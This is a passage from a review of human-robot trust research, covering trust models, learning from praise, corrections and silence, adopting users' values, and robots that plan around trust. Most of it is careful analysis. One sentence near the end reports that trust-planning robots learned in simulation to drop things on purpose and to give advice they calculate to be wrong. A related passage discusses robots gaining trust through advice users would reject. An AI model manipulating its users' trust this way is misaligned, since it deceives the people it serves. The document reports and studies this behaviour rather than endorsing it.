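A fairly small error in the robot's estimate of trust can lead it to the wrong hypothesis. When the hurried user's trust is 0.9, this happens if the robot assumes any value below about 0.76. That is an error of about 0.14, close to the typical error of 0.127 in Bhat and colleagues' predictions of trust in their earlier experiment.

The robot can't detect such an error from the acceptance rate alone, because t and q are interchangeable in the formula for accepting. A hurried user with a trust of 0.9 accepts 91% of recommendations to use the vehicle, and so does a health-minded user with a trust of 0.1. The robot could distinguish them by recommending that they go in without the vehicle, which the hurried user would accept 99% of the time and the health-minded one only 19%. However, to gather information this way, the robot would have to give advice that it expects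 to be bad for its user.

Bhat and colleagues' robot estimates trust with the Beta model, which also makes its inference circular. The robot needs the user's weights to judge whether its advice succeeded and so to predict trust, but it needs trust to infer the weights. Ratings from the user help to resolve this. The simulated people gave such ratings and chose actions according to the same trust-behaviour model that the robot used to interpret them, so the simulation could not show whether the model describes real people.

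The model's main assumption has some independent support. In the hospital experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, the model that linked high trust to more delegation also gave estimates of trust that corresponded to people's own ratings. But the participants also had a second task, and some may have sent the robot because they were busy, which the formula would count as trust.

The model also leaves out accidents. If people pressed the wrong button 2% of the time regardless of what they wanted, a rejection at a trust of 0.9 would favour B by only 3.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, because many of the rare rejections would be slips. And the model assumes that people who distrust a robot ignore its advice, so it can't represent someone who does the opposite of whatever the robot recommends because they think it is working against them.

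### Praise and blame depend on what the robot did before

Users who give ratings or praise instead of accepting advice pose a related problem, because they judge an action partly by what they have come to expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each person that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright one took a needlessly long route around them, and a good one took the shortest permitted route.

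The dog showed its usual behaviour in two rounds, then took the alright route in the third, whatever it had done before. After every step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward). Their feedback on the first step of the third round differed across the three conditions, even though the step was the same.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
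|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it improved on what the dog had been doing and punish it otherwise. A robot that assumed feedback depends only on the action would treat these answers as contradictory.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

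advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the robot currently does

In the dish arm example, the tidy user's rewards were −0.12 for the low carry onto the stack, −0.48 for the high one and −0.52 for a plate left beside the stack. A high carry has an advantage of about 0.04 and gets faint praise if the arm nearly always leaves plates beside the stack. Its advantage drops to about −0.36, and it gets a reprimand, once the arm nearly always carries plates low onto the stack. Over the same change, the low carry's advantage falls from about 0.40 to about zero. Praise therefore fades as the robot learns, even if the user remains pleased and has not grown tired.

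The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports this exact formula. An alright dog that took its usual route had an advantage of zero, yet people clearly punished it. They may have compared its route with the best one as well as with its past behavior, or become annoyed that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing.

A robot can misread fading praise badly. An earlier framework, TAMER, treats feedback as a sample of the reward for the robot's latest actions, and MacGlashan and colleagues report a case in which this can make a robot unlearn what it had been taught. Their own algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback f to adjust the numbers θ that control the robot's behaviour:

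change in θ = α·f·∇log π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability that the robot takes the action, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that the method reaches a local optimum if feedback follows the advantage function, and used it to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot. Because people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, the robot applies each piece of feedback to what it was doing slightly earlier.

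The user can't see π, so they must estimate it from the robot's actions. If they still judge the arm by its clumsy first week, they will praise behaviour that they would criticise in a robot they knew to be competent. To learn from their feedback, the robot then has to account for how out of date their estimate is. MacGlashan and colleagues did not measure trust, but they manipulated expectations of competence, which are a large part of trust.

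### Errors change the kind of feedback people give

A robot's performance also affects how people choose to teach. In Chi and Malle's healthcare simulation, people could respond to each action the robot proposed by telling it what to do or by evaluating the proposal. According to *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), 89.5% of teachers used both methods, switching between them in response to the task's difficulty, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle also reported that teachers' trust in the robot influenced which method they chose.

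If teachers mainly instruct robots they consider incompetent, their choice of method alone gives the robot some information about their trust. A robot that can learn from only one method would then lose information at some stage of its training. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) built a learner that infers a reward function from both instructions and numerical evaluations, and showed that it could learn a navigation task with norm-like constraints from people who used both. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) reports that a robot in a simulated building learned faster when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of how to move through each one.

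Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, tested the effect of errors more directly. They showed people six 20-second videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two, it added lettuce or tomatoes correctly. In the other four, it poured from an empty cup, failed to grasp the tomatoes, spilled onions outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. After each video, people gave the robot feedback and marked the part of the video it applied to. One group of 32 people had to either rate the robot as good or bad or pick one of seven instructions, such as "open gripper". Another group of 30 wrote whatever they liked.

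When the robot made an error, people marked a shorter part of the video and gave more detailed feedback, whether they chose from fixed options or wrote freely. Those with fixed options mostly evaluated the successes and gave instructions after the errors, while those who wrote freely wrote more about errors. A choice among seven instructions can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between good and bad, so a robot may receive its most informative feedback while it is still making errors.

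Teaching time rose after errors only in the group with fixed options. In the free-text group, the data favoured no difference by about 5 to 1. People with fixed options may have needed time to find an instruction that fitted the fault, whereas people using free text could describe it directly. A robot that used lesson length to measure how badly it had done would therefore need to account for the teacher's type of interface.

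The dishwasher pod error was an exception. People rated it the worst, but they answered it with a plain "bad" more often than the other errors. One participant said the robot seemed not to know a concept, which was hard to teach through a series of movements. Short feedback may therefore mean that the available instructions can't express what is wrong, just as the dish arm's features can't express a dislike of clatter.

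People's comments could also mislead a robot about how they judged its performance. Some people encouraged the robot after it missed the tomatoes, and others criticised it after a success because it should have added the tomatoes before the lettuce. A robot that took encouragement as approval and criticism as a sign of failure would have misread both kinds of comment. Huang and colleagues used recorded videos and required at least one comment on each, so their experiment did not measure when people would have stayed silent or how feedback changes as a robot improves.

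### Corrections of competent and clumsy robots

Wang and colleagues' experiment with the coloured shapes provides more detail about corrections. Each of the 60 participants supervised 64 attempts by a scripted arm, which was on course to succeed in either 75% or 25% of them. In half of the planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes entirely.

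People corrected the competent arm earlier than the clumsy one, although the researchers had expected them to correct it later. When the arm took short, efficient paths, people corrected the competent arm with an average of 14% of the path remaining, compared with 5% for the clumsy one. When the arm's movements revealed the goal early, the figures were 16% and 4%. The researchers found no such difference when the movements disguised the goal.

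They also expected people to miss more of the competent arm's failures and to interrupt more of the clumsy arm's successes. They report the opposite on both points. The result for missed failures matters most to a robot that learns from silence, but the published figures contradict each other.

The paper gives a missed correction rate, which is the share of planned failures that people did not correct (11.3% for the clumsy arm and 2.8% for the competent one). The false omission rate, which is the share of uncorrected attempts that were planned failures, was 4.1% for the clumsy arm and 7.1% for the competent one. Either rate can be calculated from the other using the known planned success rates and the unnecessary correction rate, which is the share of planned successes that people interrupted (2.0% for the clumsy arm and 9.8% for the competent one).

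The clumsy arm had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes per person. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, they left 5.4 of them uncorrected, along with 15.7 of the successes. The false omission rate would then be

5.4 / (5.4 + 15.7) = 26%

and not 4.1%. For the competent arm, with 16 planned failures and 48 planned successes, the same calculation gives about 1%, not 7.1%.

Differences between participants can't explain the figures for the clumsy arm. Leaving 5.4 failures uncorrected in 64 attempts means that 8.5% of all attempts were uncorrected failures, so failures must make up at least 8.5% of the uncorrected attempts. The contradiction also appears in all four appendix analyses that leave out the earliest attempts, so it is probably not a single misprint.

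The figures fit if the labels for the clumsy and competent arms were swapped in both sets of rates.

| Arm | Missed corrections after the swap | Failures left uncorrected per person | Successes left uncorrected per person | False omission rate this implies | Published rate after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 2.8% | 1.35 | 15.7 | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Competent | 11.3% | 1.80 | 43.3 | 4.0% | 4.1% |

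Swapping the labels on missed corrections alone would not be enough, because the implied false omission rates would then belong to the wrong arms.

The number of corrections provides a further check. Wang and colleagues analysed 1,411 corrections of the clumsy arm and 539 of the competent one. The published rates imply about 1,287 and 608, while the swapped rates imply about 1,409 and 567. The swapped rates therefore match the clumsy arm's count almost exactly and the competent arm's count better than the published rates do, though not perfectly.

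The names of the two measures may instead have been swapped. Missed corrections would then be 4.1% for the clumsy arm and 7.1% for the competent one. This explanation fits the rates about as well, but the number of corrections less closely.

Either explanation would reverse both the published finding and the comparison behind the researchers' advice to be more doubtful of silence when a robot is highly competent. People would have missed more failures by the competent arm, as the researchers first predicted from trust. But only the original data can show what went wrong, so neither the published finding nor its reverse is safe to use. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a later paper by members of the same group, describes the study as having 120 participants. It repeats that people corrected competent robots earlier and sometimes unnecessarily,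 but does not mention missed corrections.

The finding on unnecessary corrections also needs checking, although it doesn't depend on these figures. The published rates imply that about a quarter of all corrections of the competent arm were unnecessary, compared with fewer than 1% for the clumsy one. Yet Wang and colleagues report no significant difference between these shares. The competent arm's average of 9.8% may also reflect a few very active people, since the standard deviation is much larger, at 17 percentage points.

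Unnecessary corrections could also explain some of the evidence that people hold competent robots to a higher standard. Wang and colleagues measured how far the goal suggested by the arm's movement diverged from the right one at the moment of correction. With efficient paths, the average was 0.0051 for the competent arm and 0.0078 for the clumsy one. But when people correct an arm that is on course to succeed, the divergence should be small because the arm is heading for the right hole. If a quarter of the competent arm's corrections had a divergence near zero, they would lower an average of 0.0078 to about 0.006, even if people judged both arms' real failures equally strictly. Comparing only the corrections of planned failures would show how much of the difference remains.

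### Silence, acceptance and correction as evidence

Silence should count as evidence of approval only to the extent that the user was able to object and likely to do so if they disliked the movement. The formula for accepting advice applies here if t stands for the chance that the user is not watching and q for the chance that a watching user lets the movement pass. Suppose a watching user stops 80% of the movements they dislike and 5% of those they like. If they watch 90% of the time, silence is 3.4 times as likely after a movement they like as after one they dislike. If they watch 10% of the time, it is only 1.08 times as likely, and if they have left the room, silence is no evidence either way.

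The robot also has to take its own failure rate into account. Suppose people miss 5% of failures and never interrupt a success. For a robot that fails 75% of the time, 13% of uncorrected attempts are failures, compared with 1.6% for a robot that fails 25% of the time. Silence is equally strong evidence of success in both cases, but the first robot fails more often, so people miss more failures. If it stored every uncorrected attempt as a good example, many more of its examples would be bad.

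A supervisor's silence is often consistent with several behaviours, so the robot needs another reason to choose between them. Pronovost and colleagues have it start from behaviour it has already learned, for example from demonstrations. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, penalises the robot each time the supervisor stops it and for departing from its original behaviour. In the landing simulation, the craft trained with this method did land. A dish arm trained this way would change what the user had stopped and otherwise keep to what it had been shown. But if it had originally learned to carry plates too high and the user never objected, it would keep doing so.

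An action can be harmful even if an attentive supervisor does not correct it. Pronovost and colleagues point out that such an action can lead to a situation where intervention is unavoidable. For example, a user may not correct a robot arm's bad grip on a plate until the plate begins to slip. The robot should then trace the fault to the grip as well as to the movement that the user stopped.

When a user accepts advice, the robot should consider a range of possible trust levels instead of a single estimate. In the armoured vehicle example, suppose the robot thinks trust levels of 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely. Ten acceptances in a row then favour the health-minded hypothesis by 3.6 to 1 rather than 10,000 to 1, because a trusting user who was in a hurry could easily have accepted all ten. The robot can get stronger evidence by sometimes asking what the user would do before it gives its advice,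 since trust in the advice can't influence that choice.

Corrections are better evidence that something is wrong than of what the robot should do instead. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people, all familiar with remote control, supervised simulated robots. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, but their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A robot that copied every correction exactly would have learned many poor actions, so *Q-OIL* treats corrections as soft guidance. People who guided Wang and colleagues' physical robot arm by hand were more accurate, typically letting go very close to the right hole. How closely a robot should copy a correction therefore depends on the task and the controls.

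The force of a push is a weak indicator of how carefully the user aimed it. Wang and colleagues found that harder pushes tended to be more precise, but the correlation did not exceed 0.18 in any of their six groups. The robot also should not treat everything it did before the push as approved. Most people waited until the clumsy arm had almost finished, so its earlier movements went uncorrected even when it was heading for the wrong place.

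The timing of a correction can help explain it. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues used 3,585 corrections to train a model that predicts whether and when a person will step in, based on seven features of the arm's movement. It predicted better than a model that used only the path's efficiency. The researchers then combined the timing of each correction with where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first pushed. This identified the intended hole more accurately than position and direction alone when they left out corrections in the last tenth of the path, but adding the timing made the results worse when they included those corrections. The seven features did not include the robot's past success rate, although the group's earlier study had found that it affected when people stepped in.

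Many people corrected the arm only at the very end, when the timing of a correction was least useful. If a user pushes a dish-carrying arm just before it puts a plate down, the arm may not be able to tell whether the user objects to the height or the position. It should then ask a question that varies only one of the two before it changes the weight on either.

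## Adopting the user's values and its effect on trust

Once a robot has estimated its user's reward weights, it can plan with them instead of the weights its designers chose. Most research on value alignment assumes that this helps the people who work with the robot. Bhat and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing a robot that adopted people's values with robots that kept their own. Adoption raised trust considerably in one experiment but not at all in another, probably because the robots' own weights suited people badly in the first and well in the second.

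### The search task and the three robots

In Bhat and colleagues' user study, each participant played a soldier who had 25 minutes to search 40 sites for threats. At each site, a drone reported how likely a threat was, and the robot advised whether to take an armoured vehicle inside. Deploying the vehicle took about 15 seconds, so using it at every site would take about 10 minutes. A soldier who met a threat without it lost 5 points of health. Because 23 sites held a threat, never using the vehicle would lose the soldier 115 points, more than the full 100. After each site, the clock stopped while the participant rated their trust in the robot's advice.

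Each participant completed three missions, each with a different robot, without knowing which robot they had. The non-learner assumed that the participant shared its fixed weights. The non-adopting learner inferred the participant's weights from their choices and used them to judge whether its advice had succeeded and to predict trust and behaviour, but it still chose its recommendations with its own fixed weights. The adopting robot also used the inferred weights to choose its recommendations.

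The costs in Bhat and colleagues' simulation show how the three would differ. With its equal 10-point penalties for an injury and a delay, a robot with a weight of w on health and 1 − w on time expects the vehicle to be worth taking when

probability of a threat > (1 − w) / w

At a weight of 0.7, the vehicle is worth taking when the probability of a threat is above 43%. At 0.5, it is worth taking only if a threat is certain. Suppose a robot with a weight of 0.5 advises a health-minded participant to enter a site without the vehicle, although the drone reports a 90% chance of a threat. The participant takes the vehicle anyway and finds a threat inside.

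The non-learner counts its advice as a success, because by its own weights the injury would have been no worse than the delay. The non-adopting learner predicts that the participant will see the advice as a failure and that trust will fall, but it still gives the same kind of advice at the next site. The adopting learner changes its advice. If it started with a uniform prior, which treats every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, this one rejection raises its estimate of the participant's health weight from 0.5 to about 0.75. It would then recommend the vehicle wherever the chance of a threat was above a third.

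### Trust in the two experiments

In one experiment, with 30 students, the robots had an informed prior that Bhat and colleagues had calculated from earlier participants in the same task at the same university. This prior leaned towards saving health. In the other experiment, with 24 students, the robots had a uniform prior.

| Measure | Prior | Non-learner | Non-adopting learner | Adopting robot |
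|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Informed | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Uniform | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | Informed | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Uniform | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Informed | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| | Uniform | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | Informed | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
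| | Uniform | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | Informed | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| | Uniform | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, people trusted the adopting robot more than either other robot by about a standard deviation, and every measure of trust and reliance differed significantly. They also reported less frustration and a lower workload (31 out of 100, compared with 38 for the non-learner and 40 for the non-adopting learner). The non-adopting learner did hardly better than the non-learner, so learning the user's values did almost nothing for trust unless the robot also acted on them.

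Team performance combined the soldier's remaining health and the remaining time, weighted by the preferences each participant had stated before the mission. It did not differ significantly between the robots in either experiment. The University of Michigan's 2024 press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, reported improvements in both trust and team performance, but only the improvement in trust has statistical support. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the drone's report usually gave people enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted in much the same way whatever the robot recommended. If so, people trusted the adopting robot more because it recommended what they were already going to do. That made the work more pleasant, but the experiments found no sign that the robot's advice improved people's decisions.

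Frequent agreement also does not show that the robot had learned the right weights. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review, describes work by Sanneman and Shah that distinguishes agreement about which features matter from agreement about what to do. In the simulated version of the search, the drone mostly reports threat probabilities near 10% or 90%. A robot with a health weight of 0.7 and a user with a weight of 0.85 would choose the same action at nearly all of these sites. At a site with a 30% chance of a threat, however, the user would want the vehicle and the robot would advise against it.

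With the informed prior, adopting the user's values made no detectable difference to trust, and people intended to rely on the adopting robot less than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small changes in the adopting robot's recommendations made it harder to predict. It may also have given slightly worse advice. If its weights were already about right, updating them after every choice would mostly have added errors from users' slips and from acceptances the robot misread. The difference in intended reliance was the only significant one among seven measures, and it would not remain significant after correcting for all seven tests.

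### Why people trusted the non-learner in only one experiment

The non-learner did not update its weights in either experiment, yet average trust in it was 0.73 in one and 0.42 in the other. Its fixed weights almost certainly differed between the two. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier study with the same three robots and 12 engineering students. In that study, the uniform prior also set the weights of the robots that did not adapt, and the paper proposes setting those weights from data in a future study. The experiment with the informed prior fits that proposal. Its non-learner did not need to learn during the mission if its designers had already given it the typical preferences of similar students.

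In their simulations, Bhat and colleagues give the non-adaptive robot a weight of 0.5, which is also the mean of a uniform prior. With the simulation's costs, equal weights lead the robot to advise people never to take the vehicle. If the non-learner gave this advice to real people, each disagreement meant taking the vehicle, so they took it at about 12 sites on average. The trust-behaviour model predicts a similar figure, about 14 disagreements, for a person with a health weight of 0.72 and a trust of 0.42, if the drone reports a 90% chance of a threat at the 23 dangerous sites and 10% at the rest. This is only a rough check, because the game's costs may have differed from the simulation's.

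Initial misalignment therefore explains most of the contrast better than a difference between the two groups of students would. If the second group had been less trusting, they should have trusted the adopting robot much less too, but their average trust in it was 0.65, compared with 0.72 in the first group. Even that small gap may have come from poor advice at the first few sites, before the robot had learned much. Trust in the non-learner finished above its average with the informed prior and below it with the uniform one, as one would expect if people were gradually finding out whether its advice suited them.

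However, people were not randomly assigned to the experiments. Each person also met all three robots, so the two poor advisers in the uniform experiment may have looked worse beside the good one. A direct test would give the same people two non-learning robots, one with a health weight of 0.5 and the other with the average health weight of earlier users.

The experiments are thus as informative about default weights as about adoption. A robot that had good defaults but did not learn earned at least as much trust as one that adopted the user's values but started without such defaults. A designer who can collect data from similar users may therefore get most of the benefit before anyone uses the robot. But defaults that are good on average can be wrong for an individual. If they favour health, a user in a hurry would get overcautious advice, and the average ratings of 30 students would hardly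 reveal the problem. Bhat and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more in a population more varied than students at one university.

The favourable result also comes from fewer people than one might expect from the number of publications. The user study published with the simulations is the same uniform-prior experiment, with the same 24 participants. In the 2023 study, people also trusted the adopting robot most, according to a questionnaire after each mission. But Bhat and colleagues were still collecting data when they published that study, so its 12 participants may be among the 24.

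### When misalignment costs trust

In the simulations by Bhat and colleagues, misalignment reduced trust mainly when the task was dangerous. The worst case was a cautious person with a risk-taking robot in a town where 70% of sites held a threat. Trust stayed much higher in a town where only 30% of sites did.

The reason is how the simulated people judged advice. After each site, they used their own weights to compare the outcome of the recommended action with what would have happened under the other action. For someone with a health weight of 0.7, advice to go in without the vehicle succeeds whenever the site is empty. A robot that always gives this advice succeeds 70% of the time in the safer town and 30% in the dangerous one. If successes and failures counted equally, trust would settle near 0.7 and 0.3.

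Misalignment also matters only if it changes what the robot recommends. A simulated person with a health weight below 0.5 prefers to go in without the vehicle, and a robot with a weight of 0.5 recommends the same. Adopting such people's values made no clear difference to their trust at any level of danger.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that value alignment is necessary for trust only when risks are high, which is a reason to be careful with trust earned in safe conditions. A cautious user who has searched a quiet district with a risk-taking robot has seen mostly good outcomes and may trust it highly. If the team then moves to a dangerous district, the user will trust the robot too much at first and may be injured before learning to trust it less. Alignment therefore matters for calibrating trust even in the safe district, where the user cannot tell whether the robot is aligned.

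Alignment can also fail to produce trust. When both the simulated person and the robot were extremely cautious, trust was generally very low even though their weights matched. The person judged the robot's advice by what happened, not by the expected reward that the robot was maximising. For example, suppose the health weight is 0.95 and a site has a 10% chance of a threat. Going in with the vehicle loses 0.5 points for the delay, while going in without it loses 0.95 points on average, so the robot is right to recommend the vehicle. But nine times out of ten there is no threat, and the person sees that they lost time for nothing and marks the advice as a failure.

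How far this applies to real people is uncertain, because the simulation assumes that people judge advice only by its outcome. Participants in the experiments saw the drone's threat estimate again when they rated their trust, so some may have recognised that a precaution was sensible even though it turned out to be unnecessary. Bhat and colleagues ran no experiment at low risk, so their finding that misalignment matters less when risk is low comes only from simulated people.

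### More than two values

The search task involves only health and time, so one number can describe how a person trades them off. That number is assumed to be constant, although a soldier with two minutes left and ten sites to search might accept risks they would have refused earlier. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, used an online study to learn how people's weights depend on the situation. In simulation, a robot that used these varying weights did better on both trust and team performance than one with constant weights. The researchers chose the levels of risk to bring out a difference between the two robots, so the result shows that varying weights can help, but not how often they would.

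By late 2026, no one seemed to have directly replicated the trust experiments with more than two values. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) comes closest in subject. The study measured how 89 people ranked ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement, and then had each person consult five artificial advisers before entering a building to rescue a hostage. Each adviser expressed two of the ten values, ranging from the person's most important pair to their least important. All five gave the same warning about traces of gunpowder, followed by remarks that reflected their values.

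People trusted an adviser more when they felt that it shared their values. The rank correlation was 0.46, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. But people rated advisers with their third and fourth most important values as more similar to themselves than advisers with their top two, which the researchers had designed to be the most similar. The researchers therefore had to analyse perceived similarity instead of their own categories, and people may have felt that an adviser shared their values because they already trusted it. A robot may gain no trust by adopting its user's values if the user doesn't notice.

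Yuan and colleagues' game with robot scouts had four goals and real players, but the scouts in every group tried to adopt the player's values. The study therefore compared explanations and did not test how adopting those values affects trust.

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends alignment to more preferences but tests it only on simulated people. In its model, a person and a robot work towards a reward that only the person knows. The person can teach more effectively if they know what the robot currently believes, but they have to infer that from its actions. The method represents the person's uncertainty with 100 guesses about the robot's beliefs. After each robot action, it gives more weight to the guesses that would have made that action likely, then draws a new set of 100 using those weights.

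In a simulated kitchen with up to ten recipes, the robot had to work out which dish the person wanted from the ingredients they picked. It became more confident in the right dish with this method than with three alternatives, and in the larger kitchens, the person and robot also completed the most dishes with it. The method also performed best in a grid world where people liked some locations and disliked others.

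Li and colleagues then varied β, which measures how reliably the simulated person picks the better option. At β = 10, the person's estimate of the robot's beliefs settled after about 80 steps, compared with 260 at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it never settled, because the person's choices were too random to teach the robot anything. But the robot learned the person's values less well at β = 10 than at β = 5, even though the person understood its beliefs better. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are less likely to choose actions that teach the robot.

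A user can therefore know exactly what a robot believes about their preferences even when the robot is wrong. That user would have the information needed to calibrate their trust, and should trust the robot less. Bhat and colleagues' participants could not see the robot's beliefs and had to judge its values from its advice. No experiment has combined the two approaches by showing people with several competing preferences what a robot believes about them and measuring their trust as it adopts those beliefs.

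### When a robot should adopt its user's values

The case for adopting the user's values is clearest when the user bears the consequences and the right answer depends only on what the user wants. The Michigan press release gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that recommends exercises. Some patients accept more pain to recover quickly, while others prefer a slower recovery that hurts less. A robot with one fixed trade-off would serve some patients badly, however well it judged their strength, and the uniform-prior experiment suggests that those patients would come to distrust it. Bhat and colleagues cite work by Natarajan and colleagues in which users trusted automated cars more when the cars adapted to their changing driving preferences.

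The objection that adapting makes a robot unpredictable rests on one fragile result, and nobody had told the participants which of their robots adapted. A robot might not seem erratic if it said that it would recommend the vehicle more often from now on, and why. Failing to adapt can also make a robot hard to predict. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired people who avoided or sought risk with robots that assumed the right or the wrong attitude to risk. In its simulated trials, the robot's actions were more surprising to the person when the assumption was wrong.

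Unpredictability is still a reason to adapt slowly. Starting from a uniform prior, the robot that adopts the user's values can change its advice at most of the later sites after a single rejection, which may have been a mistake. Designers could start the robot from an informed prior, which a single choice would shift less, or have it ask the user before making a large change. They should also expect weaker evidence as adoption succeeds, because users who trust the robot reveal less about their values when they accept its advice.

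A user may also be mistaken. A robot can adopt a person's values without copying their choices, so it matters whether the mistake concerns facts or values. Suppose a health-minded soldier finds three empty sites in a row and decides to enter the next one without the vehicle, although the drone reports a 70% chance of a threat. A robot that gave health the same weight as the soldier does would advise against it. Bhat and colleagues cite Milli and colleagues, who argue that a robot should not always obey a person who acts irrationally, but should rely on its estimate of what the person wants. That estimate is hard to make, because a robot that treats the soldier's choice as deliberate will conclude that they care less about their health, and will then adopt the mistake as if it were a value.

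Bhat and colleagues suggest that a robot should sometimes adopt only part of the user's values, particularly if the user is extremely cautious. Suppose the user has a health weight of 0.95, the designers prefer 0.7, and the robot uses the midpoint of 0.825. The robot would recommend the vehicle only where the chance of a threat exceeds 21%, instead of 5%. The user would see fewer unnecessary precautions and might trust the robot more. But by the user's own weights, going without the vehicle at a site with a 10% chance of a threat is the wrong decision and loses 0.45 points on average. The robot would gain trust by giving advice that the user would reject if they thought it through. Explaining why a precaution was sensible, even though there turned out to be no threat, would address the same problem without giving up alignment. A compromise is easier to defend when the designers know something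 that the user doesn't, for example that avoiding all pain in the first weeks of rehabilitation leads to a poor recovery.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that people's expectations and values keep changing in response to what a machine does, so a robot cannot treat them as fixed. A patient who has had a month of gentle exercises may come to regard mild effort as painful. If the robot then adopts that view, it adopts a preference it helped create. Their preliminary study showed only that people could tell when someone was driving a four-legged robot competently, so the argument about values remains theoretical.

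Adopting the user's values does not by itself prevent harm to others. In the search task, the only person at risk is the soldier whom the participant plays. A care home has residents, staff and relatives, and a robot that adopts one person's values may act against another's. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) describes such a conflict. Staff can work better with a robot that reports on residents' physical and psychological condition, but residents may feel watched if it does so without their consent. If the robot adopted the staff's weights, staff might trust it more and residents less. Better inference would not resolve this conflict, because even a robot that inferred both groups' weights perfectly would have to choose between them.

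Before the robot begins to learn a user's preferences, someone therefore has to decide which trade-offs that user may set. A care home resident could decide how hard the robot should push them to exercise, since the effort and the benefit are theirs. The home and the residents would have to agree on what the robot reports to staff, and on exceptions such as a fall. A car passenger's preference for speed shouldn't reduce the distance the car leaves for a cyclist. Within such limits, the robot can start with the typical preferences of similar users and adjust to the individual's as it gathers evidence.

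## Letting the robot plan around the user's trust

A robot that can predict its user's trust can also choose actions to change it. In the mildest case, it starts with easy jobs so that the user has some evidence of its ability before the hard ones. But such planners have also learned, mostly in simulation, to drop things on purpose and to give advice they calculate to be wrong.

### Trust as a hidden state

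Chen and colleagues gave their table-clearing robot a planner called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which chooses a sequence of actions when it can't observe everything that affects the outcome. The robot can see which objects are left on the table but not how much the person trusts it, so it keeps a probability for each trust level from 1 to 7 and updates these after every success, failure or intervention. It then picks the actions that should earn the team the most points over the whole task, including points that depend on later trust.

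The planner needs a trust dynamics model and a trust-behaviour model, and Chen and colleagues fitted both to data from 222 people online. In the trust-behaviour model, trust determines b, the person's estimate of the robot's chance of succeeding with an object. The person lets the robot proceed with probability

P(proceed) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)), where v = b·(points for success) + (1 − b)·(points for failure)

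The can is still worth 2 or −4 points, and the glass 3 or −9. A bottle earns 1 point if the robot moves it and 0 if it falls. The table compares a person who trusts the robot (b = 0.9) with one who doesn't (b = 0.5), using made-up values of b.

| Object | Trusting person lets it proceed | Distrustful person lets it proceed | Letting it proceed favours trust by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 71% | 62% | 1.1 to 1 |
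| Can | 80% | 27% | 3 to 1 |
| Glass | 86% | 5% | 18 to 1 |

The robot learns almost nothing when a person lets it take a bottle, because nobody has much reason to stop it. It would learn the most by reaching for the glass, but breaking the glass would also do the most damage, so the can is a reasonable test with less risk. If the robot starts with a 50% estimate that the person trusts it, and the person stops it from taking the can, that estimate falls to 21%.

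The model that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one that didn't (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), and it had more adjustable parameters.

### Moving the bottles first

A robot that ignores trust reaches for the glass first because it is worth the most. People who have not yet seen the robot succeed often stop it, and the team earns nothing. Chen and colleagues' planner moved the bottles first, because people tend to allow that regardless of how much they trust the robot, and left the glass until last.

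The researchers compared the two robots with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real arm. Online, people stopped the trust-planning robot 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In person, nobody stopped it on the can, and people stopped it 71% less often on the glass. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly more in both experiments. Average trust did not differ significantly between the robots, so the benefit seems to have come from when people trusted the robot rather than how much they trusted it overall. The robot never failed in these experiments, so the trust it gained was warranted.

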